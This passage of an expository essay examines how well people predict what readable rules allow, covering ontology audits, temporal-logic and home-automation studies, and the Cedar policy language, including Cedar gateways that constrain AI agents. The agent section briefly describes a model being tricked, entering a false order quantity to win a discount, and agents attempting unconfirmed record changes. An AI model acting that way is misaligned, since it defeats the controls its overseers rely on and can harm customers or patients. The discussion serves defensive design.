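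Neither standard would catch the amputation error in its simple form. Finger amputation comes under hand amputation, which comes under amputation, so the three form a single line and any two share one closest broader concept. "Finger amputation" and "hand amputation" also have similar names and definitions. An editor who consistently makes the same mistake produces a tidy hierarchy. Conversely, an untidy part of the hierarchy may not contain an error, so someone with medical knowledge still has to examine it. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* cites evidence that defects are more common in parts of a knowledge base that follow no explicit modeling pattern, which helps auditors decide where to look first.

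Missing conclusions are even harder to find, because a conclusion the system never draws has no justification to examine. The 2011 audit discovered that SNOMED CT did not classify a heart attack as an ischemic heart disease, but only because the auditors expected that classification. Lee and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, such as a wrong relationship, from errors of omission, such as an absent one. When they tried out their framework on 58 Canadian concepts for computed tomography scans, Lee, who had more than ten years' experience with SNOMED CT, looked for both kinds of error by hand.

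Language models might help with both. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) gave models a set of statements and a proposed conclusion, drawn partly from SNOMED CT. In one task, the model had to decide whether the statements were enough to prove the conclusion, pick out the useful ones, and suggest in plain words what might be missing. This tests reasoning about a conclusion the researchers supplied, whereas an audit would have to find the doubtful conclusions first.

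A classifier already does the first part of that task exactly, and pinpointing does the second. A language model would be more useful for reading through millions of inclusions and picking out the ones that a doctor would find odd. It could make some mistakes, because an editor could use the classifier and a justification to check quickly why each inclusion follows. The editor would still have to decide whether the inclusion is medically false.

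## Experiments in which people predict behavior from readable rules

Campbell, McDermott and Lenat described surprises from systems they had built themselves. Only a few researchers have run controlled experiments that count how often people given readable rules can work out what the rules allow. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must be true at which times. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

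### Judging whether a robot will win

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, who each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case consisted of a starting map and a set of rules for the robot's movements, written in signal temporal logic (STL). To win, the robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding opponents, who never moved. People chose among three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them.

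A simplified example shows what the task demands. Suppose the robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent. Its rules are these:

1. At some step from 0 to 30, the robot is on the goal.
2. At every step from 0 to 15, the robot is more than one square from every opponent.

The two rules don't guarantee a win, because the second one stops applying too early. A robot that obeys both rules wins if it takes a safe route straight to the goal, but loses if it waits until step 16, walks past an opponent and arrives at step 25.

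On average, people answered 45 percent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33 percent. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases the researchers drew from, so a person who always gave that answer would have averaged 50 percent.

People tended to answer that the rules guaranteed a win. They were usually right when the rules did guarantee one and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found it. One such plan shows only that the robot can win, not that it always will. An auditor who made the same mistake would approve rules that permit a failure.

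The researchers presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The length of the rules, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also made no significant difference, though even the longest were short compared with rules for real robots.

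Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity went with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.28. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes the experts as only marginally better than complete novices. The experts were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

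Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability might be true in some restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". The paper is more cautious and does not apply its figures directly to real-world robots. All the participants were new to the task, and on a map this small an engineer could use a computer to search for a losing plan. The experiment is good evidence against relying on unaided reading, which seemed to be the intended method in many of the 25 papers.

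### Reading statements and combining them

Siu and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which students in a course on formal specification read texts in Z, a notation for describing what software should do. The students had just been studying Z, but their accuracy still fell as the questions moved beyond recognizing symbols. They correctly interpreted symbols 89 percent of the time, logical implications 79 percent, and operations that the text left incomplete 63 percent.

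An editor of SNOMED CT has to do more than recognize symbols too. Pinpointing can reduce a strange conclusion to about seven statements, but the editor still has to see why they imply it. Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied this problem in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011). One of their examples, simplified here, has four statements about films:

1. No person is a movie.
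2. Anything whose violence levels are all high is R-rated.
3. Everything R-rated is a movie.
4. Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

Together these statements imply that there are no people. Anyone with a violence level would be a movie, by statement 4. Anyone without one would also be a movie, by statements 2 and 3, because in logic "all of this person's violence levels are high" is true when the person has none. But statement 1 rules out a person being a movie.

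People easily miss the second case because in ordinary speech nobody says that all of a thing's violence levels are high when it has none. Horridge and colleagues devised a score for how hard a set of statements is to follow and tested it on people who used the language. The score accounts for such traps and for the number and variety of expressions. SNOMED CT's editors avoid this trap because the logic they use is too limited to express statement 2.

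### Door locks and other home automation

Many people now write rules for their own homes, usually of the form "if this happens, then do that". Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, designed an electronic door lock with four features, listed here in order of priority:

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Electronic Operation | locks or unlocks the door on request, for 1 minute |
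| Intruder Defense | keeps the door locked while sensors detect a possible intruder |
| Hands-Free Entry | unlocks the door for 3 minutes when a resident's car arrives |
| Night Lock | keeps the door locked at night |

The highest-priority feature that has a current setting controls the lock. If no feature has a current setting, the lock stays as it is.

Suppose a resident drives home during the day with a lot of shopping and is still carrying bags in five minutes later. Hands-Free Entry unlocked the door on arrival, and its setting expired after three minutes. No other feature has a setting, so the door stays unlocked. At night, the door would lock after three minutes, because Night Lock would take over as soon as Hands-Free Entry expired.

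Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* reports that 87 percent of the people in a study with Zave, published in 2017, got the shopping question wrong. If they had been guessing, about half would have been right, so most must have shared a mistaken idea of how the lock worked. Yarosh thinks people expect an automated lock to err on the side of locking. Nobody answered every question correctly, and the person who came closest was a lawyer.

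The 2015 paper reports a much better overall figure. In a pilot study, 20 employees of a large company read a 350-word manual and answered questions about 20 scenarios, and 88 percent of their answers were correct. The two results can't come from the same 20 people, since 87 percent of 20 isn't a whole number, but they are compatible. People can predict most scenarios correctly even if nearly all of them fail on one where the rules conflict with their expectations. An average over scenarios therefore depends heavily on how many such conflicts the researchers include.

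Zave and colleagues found that people easily understood that a setting lasts for a fixed time, but had trouble with what happens when that time runs out. The lock might switch over, return to its previous state, go to some default or stay as it is. Each of the simple mental models people used gave the right answer in some situations but not all.

When the researchers asked how to explain the lock to a guest staying for a week, the most common answer was to tell the guest that the keypad always works. That is a property prediction, and it is correct for a guest who knows the passcode, because no other feature can override Electronic Operation. People who couldn't reliably work out the lock's state had still found a guarantee that holds for every combination of the other three features.

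Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested 153 people on prewritten home-automation rules. Half of the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, involving the order of events, timing or mistaken expectations. For most kinds of bug, people predicted a rule's behavior less accurately when it had the bug.

People can mispredict what even a single readable rule will do. The rule "if it starts raining, close the window" does nothing when someone opens the window ten minutes into a storm, because the rain has already started. A reader who takes the rule to mean "keep the window closed while it rains" will wrongly predict that the window will close. Changing "if" to "when" is unlikely to prevent this mistake, since *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports that neither word helps people who don't program to understand the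 timing of a trigger.

### A formula that people could predict but not correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people on a different kind of readable model, a formula learned from sales data for estimating the price of a New York apartment. The simpler version started from a fixed amount, then added a set sum for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. A longer version used eight factors but gave the same rounded estimates for almost every apartment in the study. Some people saw the numbers in the formula and others saw only its estimates.

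In the first experiment, people saw ten apartments with the model's price estimates and the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would estimate, saw its estimate, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-factor formula were the best at predicting its estimates. Of all these experiments, this is the clearest case of reading the rules helping people predict, and the model's output takes only a few steps of arithmetic to work out. People who saw all eight numbers were the worst, worse even than those who saw only the examples.

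The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although hardly anyone with one bedroom would pay that much for them. Most people didn't lower their own estimates enough to correct for this, and those who could see the formula lowered theirs less than those who couldn't. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people who had no model gave lower estimates than those who had one.

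Here people failed to notice that an apartment was unusual, even though the screen showed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and the formula visibly ignored the relation between them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail of the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People in the third experiment, who had to write down their own estimate before they learned about the model, were also better at correcting it.

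A display can highlight unusual cases only if someone has already identified them. This was easy for the researchers because they had chosen the apartment for being unusual, but SNOMED CT's auditors did not know in advance which cases were unusual.

### Training and better displays

Training seems to help people read rules before it helps them work out the consequences. In experiments on the specification language Z by Vinter and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues also describe, short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Years of experience were the best predictor of accuracy. Even trained computer scientists sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world.

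Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgment by making them work through examples. Their 55 participants judged whether a robot's STL rules guaranteed a win in a simpler game. One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering yes, or one losing path before answering no. For one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each path obeyed the rules.

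| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the comparison covered only about 45 people and could easily have missed an improvement of 5 points. The scores are also not evidence of progress since the first experiment, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent.

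The exercise also had a design weakness, because three winning paths don't show that every path wins. A person who already believes the rules are sound can find three without ever looking for a losing one. Making everyone search for a losing path first might have worked better.

Tools that work out consequences for people have had more success. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a program that produces an example satisfying a given formula. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, found it useful for finding where a formula's meaning differed from what they had intended. They based this on their own experience and did not run an experiment.

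*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) tested a tool that simulates home-automation rules step by step and warns of possible conflicts between them. In an exploratory study, the tool helped 15 people find and understand problems in sets of rules.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, observed 30 people for a total of 84 hours as they tried to repair rules in a simulated house. In one case, rules meant to keep a room bright sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants who had only the rules often failed to fix them. Participants given either of two debugging tools did significantly better. Both tools suggested repairs and showed what each repair would have done in the past. One relied on users to mark when something had gone wrong, and the other inferred this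 from actions such as closing a shade soon after it opened.

These tools help mainly by running the rules, so people don't have to predict the result themselves. But they are only as informative as the cases they show, so a repair that would have worked all last week may fail in the first week of winter.

Another approach is to let people state the property they want and have a computer write rules that ensure it or repair the existing ones. AutoTap does this for homes, according to an abstract in the NSF Public Access Repository. A user might specify, for example, that the window must never be open while it is raining. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes stating properties than writing rules.

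People can also find it hard to state the property they want checked. In a survey of 447 people, also listed in the repository, more than 90 percent wrote a suitable policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others. Participants also did not always object to the patterns that checking tools flag as faults, so residents still have to decide whether they want a property that a computer can verify in their house.

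### The Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines

A computer can also check reasoning that is too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The original hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published no paper, only source code for the proof checker Lean (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

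*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the code is 17.4 million lines long. Anyone can open the files and examine any step, but a person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to finish, and ten seconds is rarely enough to understand a line. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so ordinary prose would not have solved the problem.

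The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Torres relates their checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

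1. Does the formal statement match the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks each step?

People only need to read the statement and its definitions to answer the first question, as with the Coq proof about five-state machines. Computers mostly answer the second and third. The fourth question is serious because, as Aaronson notes, kernel bugs have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He also points out that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but so far none that had one.

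On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand for human readers, that tried to prove the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Its arguments were much easier to read than 17.4 million lines of Lean, but that did not make them more reliable.

The Lean check does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Until then, they can use the theorem with confidence, but they will have trouble adapting its methods to other problems.

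The proof also implies that a particular Turing machine will run forever. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson had earlier designed the machine, which has 744 states and halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Its table has at most 1,488 entries, which a person could read in a day, but before November 2026 nobody could prove whether it would halt.

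## Cedar: a policy language restricted so that it can be checked

Nobody could write that machine in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programmers use Cedar for *authorization*, which means deciding who may do what in an application, such as read a document or issue a refund. Its designers left out features that would have made the rules too hard to check, so a computer can answer questions about every possible request.

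### Permit rules and forbid rules

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes the language's design. A request identifies the requester, the action and the thing to be acted on, sometimes with details such as the time. Each rule either permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It denies all other requests, so with no rules it denies every request.

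The order of the rules does not affect Cedar's decision, which depends only on whether any permit rule matches and whether any forbid rule matches. No rule can change the facts that another rule tests. Every set of Cedar rules is therefore confluent, so no one has to check each set for confluence, as Starburst's programmers had to.

Cedar rules can still interact in ways people miss. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with a single rule, which lets people view any photo they own and any image file that isn't private. A programmer splits it into three rules that look equivalent:

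1. Permit: owners may view their photos.
2. Permit: anyone may view an image file.
3. Forbid: nobody may view a private file.

Owners can no longer see their own private photos, because a forbid rule overrides every permit rule. But rules interact in much simpler ways than in XCON. Adding a permit rule can never cause Cedar to deny a request it used to allow, and adding a forbid rule can never cause it to allow one it used to deny.

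A less obvious danger is that Cedar ignores any rule that refers to an attribute that doesn't exist, and decides the request using the other rules. A forbid rule with a misspelled attribute may therefore forbid nothing. Cedar's *validator* catches such mistakes by comparing the rules with a *schema*, a list of the application's actions, types of data and their attributes.

### What the designers left out

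Cedar has no general loops and no recursion, and programmers can't define their own functions. Most operations take a fixed amount of time, and the few that go through a collection stop at its end. Every decision therefore finishes, and Rice's theorem does not apply to a language this limited.

To answer questions about all requests, a program translates the rules into a logical formula and gives it to an *SMT solver*, which looks for values that make the formula true. This is similar to 3-SAT, except that the variables can also stand for numbers, text and sets.

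Groups made the translation difficult. In Cedar, a team can belong to a larger team, but no team can belong to itself, directly or through other teams. Unless the solver is given this requirement, it may report a problem that could arise only if the requirement were broken. But stating the requirement for every possible team makes the solver's problem undecidable, and in practice the solver may run out of time. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any set of rules refers to only a limited number of people, teams and things, so it is enough to state the requirement for those.

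The resulting analysis is sound, like Starburst's, but also *complete*, meaning that every problem it reports is real. Cedar's designers could avoid false alarms like Starburst's because they chose the language and the analysis together.

### Can a contractor reach payroll data?

Suppose a company stores its documents in an application with two actions, reading and exporting, and these three rules:

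1. Permit: a member of the finance team may read any document in the payroll folder.
2. Permit: the owner of a document may read or export it.
3. Forbid: a contractor may not read any document in the payroll folder.

The third rule looks like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"contractors",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"payroll"
);
```

An auditor wants to know whether a contractor can ever get at payroll data. Let *C* mean that the person asking is a contractor, *F* that they are on the finance team, *O* that they own the document, *P* that it is in the payroll folder, and *R* that the action is reading rather than exporting. Cedar allows a request exactly when this formula is true:

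((*F* and *P* and *R*) or *O*) and not (*C* and *P* and *R*)

The auditor asks the solver whether this formula can be true when *C* and *P* are both true, and it can. In that case, the last part of the formula requires *R* to be false, so the action is exporting. Rule 1 covers only reading, so *O* must be true. The solver returns an example of such a request, in which a contractor exports a payroll document they own.

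The auditor repairs rule 3 by removing the condition about reading, so that it forbids contractors to do anything with payroll documents. The question is now whether this can be true:

*C* and *P* and ((*F* and *P* and *R*) or *O*) and not (*C* and *P*)

The formula can't be true, because it requires *C* and *P* to be both true and not both true. The solver finds that no values work, which proves that Cedar will deny every such request, however many people and documents the company has.

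The proof will also hold after new rules are added, because no permit rule can override rule 3. A later programmer can break the guarantee only by changing or deleting rule 3, whereas XCON's maintainers had no such assurance when they added rules.

The guarantee is narrower than the auditor's original question, because it covers only documents in the payroll folder and people whom the application lists as contractors. If someone in finance copies the salaries into a different folder or emails them to a contractor, the contractor can get the data even though the rules work exactly as proved.

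### Solver times and bugs in Cedar itself

Cutler and colleagues timed the solver on three example applications. They replaced each rule that listed several actions with separate rules for each action, then had the solver check whether the new set allowed exactly the same requests as the original. The check took between 45 and 120 milliseconds.

They then added a new action to the schema and made it a member of one of the listed actions. The original rules covered the new action but the separate rules did not, so the two sets were no longer equivalent, even though nobody had edited either. Someone comparing only the text of the rules could not have noticed the difference, but the solver found it in 55 to 134 milliseconds.

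These results are only as reliable as Cedar's own code. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how the developers checked it. They wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean and used Lean's proof checker to prove seven properties of it, including that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that Cedar denies requests by default, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that every function terminates. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714.

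Companies run a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust, a language better suited to fast software. The developers compared it with the model by *differential testing*, giving both versions millions of random inputs and looking for different answers, but they did not prove that the two match. They also tested some properties of the Rust code directly.

Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, and the two kinds of testing exposed another 21. One of the four could make the validator run forever, and testing had missed it because random inputs almost never triggered it. Many of the 21 were in code that had no Lean model, such as the part that reads the text of a rule, so the proofs could not have exposed them.

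Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. In one, the Rust program handled the operator `in` incorrectly. Rule 3 above uses that operator twice, so a correct proof about the payroll rules would not have guaranteed a correct decision. The developers have fixed all nine. The Lean project reports that they now release a new version only when its model, proofs and tests are up to date. They run about 100 million random tests a night, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Varun Pant.

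At first, the developers had only a paper proof that the translation into formulas was correct. By the time AWS released the analysis tools in June 2025, they had a proof in Lean.

### Zelkova

The best evidence that this kind of analysis works outside small examples comes from Zelkova, which Amazon built earlier to analyze the rules that control access to its cloud services. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Like Cedar, the language it analyzes has rules that allow and rules that deny, it has no loops, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

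In one example, the rules for a university course let everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. Zelkova can prove that students and teaching assistants have all the access they need. It can also show that anyone may read the class roster, and that anyone who isn't a student may read the answers.

In this language, a rule can use wildcards that stand for any text, which makes the analysis PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it could take impractically long. Yet Zelkova answered 99 percent of questions about real rules in under 160 milliseconds. It was already running millions of times a day in 2018, and by 2022 Amazon was making a billion solver queries a day.

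If the solver runs out of time when Amazon checks whether stored data is open to the public, Amazon assumes the data is public and blocks access. This is the safe choice, but it can lock out people who should have access. Amazon's engineers tried a newer solver that did better on many questions but timed out on some that the old one had answered, so they kept both.

They also found that most customers would not write down a property to check, so they had the tool produce a short list of who outside the customer's organization has access. The customer then decides whether each entry is acceptable. A similar list would have helped SNOMED CT's auditors, but a short list is possible here only because outside access is a narrow question.

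Other companies have used the same technique for targeted audits. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a software company that needed to prove that its own staff's accounts could never reach customer data. The company built a tool for this on top of an existing solver.

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, whose speakers had built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That may be true for a company with a few simple rules, where someone can spot by eye a rule that carelessly grants access to everyone, but it is less convincing when rules and exceptions overlap. Backes and colleagues noted that some customers had been searching their rules for suspicious patterns, which can miss access that results from several rules together.

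### What Cedar cannot express

Production rules like XCON's can imitate any Turing machine, but Cedar rules can only test facts, not change them, so nobody could use Cedar to write a general reasoner, XCON, a chess program or a theorem prover. A programmer could put Cedar inside a larger program that calls it repeatedly and updates the facts after each decision. The whole program might then be as hard to predict as any other, and Cedar's analysis would cover only one decision at a time.

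Cedar can't express some ordinary access rules. Suppose a social network wants to show a post to friends of the author's friends. Cedar can check whether someone is on the author's list of friends, but it can't search each of those friends' own lists. The application would have to work out the larger list and supply it with the request. Cedar would then decide correctly based on that list, but the solver could not check whether the list was right.

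Competing languages are less restricted. Rego, which is based on the logic language Datalog, lets programmers write recursive rules and define their own ways of combining them. No algorithm can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent, so Cutler and colleagues expect a comparable analyzer for Rego to be difficult to build. Rego was also 43 to 81 times slower than Cedar on their three examples, but they designed Cedar and chose the examples, so the comparison may favor Cedar.

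These restrictions matter little for authorization, because most access decisions depend on a few facts about the person and the resource they request. The same restrictions would rule out almost everything people want from an AI system, so engineers have begun to use Cedar for only one part of such a system.

### Limiting an AI agent with Cedar rules

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced a service that uses Cedar to control AI agents. A language model decides what to do and calls tools, such as a refund system. Each call goes through a gateway, which blocks it unless the Cedar rules allow it. The rules are outside the agent's code, so unless someone gives the agent a tool for changing them, it can't rewrite them the way Eurisko could rewrite its safeguards.

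AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that nobody can predict or guarantee a language model's decisions in advance, and recommends treating the model as untrusted. The rules are meant to form a "safety envelope" within which the model can act freely, much as Deep Blue could choose freely among legal moves.

The arrangement lets people predict a property of the system's behavior, but almost none of its individual actions. Suppose the only rule about refunds permits those under $500. Anyone can then be sure that no refund of $500 or more will get through the gateway, whatever the model outputs and even if someone has tricked it. But they can't tell from the rule whether a particular customer will get a refund, or how much it will be.

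The property also doesn't limit the total amount refunded. The agent could issue a hundred refunds of $499, for a total of $49,900, because Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. The application could supply a running total with each request, and a rule could limit that total, but the guarantee would then depend on the application's code adding up the refunds correctly.

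Similarly, a rule can only test the information it receives. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits a bulk discount if the customer is in the platinum tier and the order is for at least 50 items. The tier comes from the customer's login credentials, which the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's request. If the customer orders 5 items and the model enters 50, the rule permits the discount. To prevent this, the discount tool would have to check the actual order.

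Since June, companies have also been able to base the gateway's decisions on the results of content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The filters are meant to detect things like malicious instructions hidden in a document. A solver might prove that the gateway blocks every call the filters flag, but not that the filters flag every attack.

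Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried the approach on agents that handle medical records. They had a language model translate an 88-rule policy from English into Cedar, supplemented the result with rules from an existing tool, and replayed recordings of agents at work. They counted how often Cedar would have blocked a run in which the agent tried to change a record:

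| Tasks | Runs with an attempted change | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 259 | 253 |
| Designed to provoke violations | 99 | 99 |

Mondl and colleagues present the high rates as a success, because earlier researchers had written checks by hand for only 23 of the 88 rules. But Cedar also blocked nearly every run on the ordinary tasks, and a single rule forbidding all changes would have scored even higher. The agents may have broken the policy each time, since the policy requires them to get confirmation before a change and the benchmark was not designed with it in mind. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but it did not test whether an agent could still do useful work under them.

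Mondl and colleagues warn that if the rules are too strict, developers may turn the protection off altogether. They also point out that Cedar can block an agent's tool calls but not what it says, so an agent blocked from changing a prescription could still tell a patient to take the wrong dose.

### Policies and proofs written by language models

AWS says that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar rules. Experiments on other kinds of readable rules give reason to doubt this, as does another of AWS's examples. In it, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "unless the order includes limited-edition products and is for more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the rule looks stricter. AWS's analysis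 tool reports that the new version is more permissive.

Such tools matter more now that language models draft many of the rules. In AWS's service, a person describes a policy in English and a model translates it into Cedar. The service then automatically checks the result for some kinds of mistake, such as a rule that can never permit anything, but it can't check whether the rule is what the person wanted.

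Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, went further by specifying what the policy must do before a language model writes it. Their system breaks the English requirements into small conditions, which a reviewer (a person or another model) approves one at a time. It uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model drafts the policy, and a solver checks the draft against that specification. If the draft fails, the system gives the model a counterexample and indicates whether the policy should be stricter or looser.

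Vatsa and colleagues give the example of an album that band members and the producer may download, except for tracks under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

AutoCedar matched the correct policy in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 for the same model writing policies directly. In another 19 cases, AutoCedar's policy passed every check but was still wrong, because the target was wrong. In 17 of those 19, the policy allowed requests that the correct policy denies, which is usually the more dangerous kind of error.

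The album example shows how a target can be wrong. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download the tracks. The solver can't detect this because it works only with the vocabulary it has been given, and in that vocabulary the policy is correct.

Drafting and checking policies has become very cheap. When given a target, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in a separate benchmark, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. But Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so they can't say how much of an auditor's time it would save.

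Language models are also reducing the work of proving things about programs, which has always been laborious. Cedar's developers wrote more than three lines of proof for every line of their model of Cedar. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, says maintaining proofs is one of the biggest burdens, since programs keep changing. It was impressed that a language model could add a missing intermediate result in another file without help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, when it was still new, completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage it. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

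As drafting and proving take less effort, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work in an audit. The solver automatically found the contractor who could export a payroll document. But the company may want to allow this if the contractor prepares the payroll, and someone there has to decide whether to.
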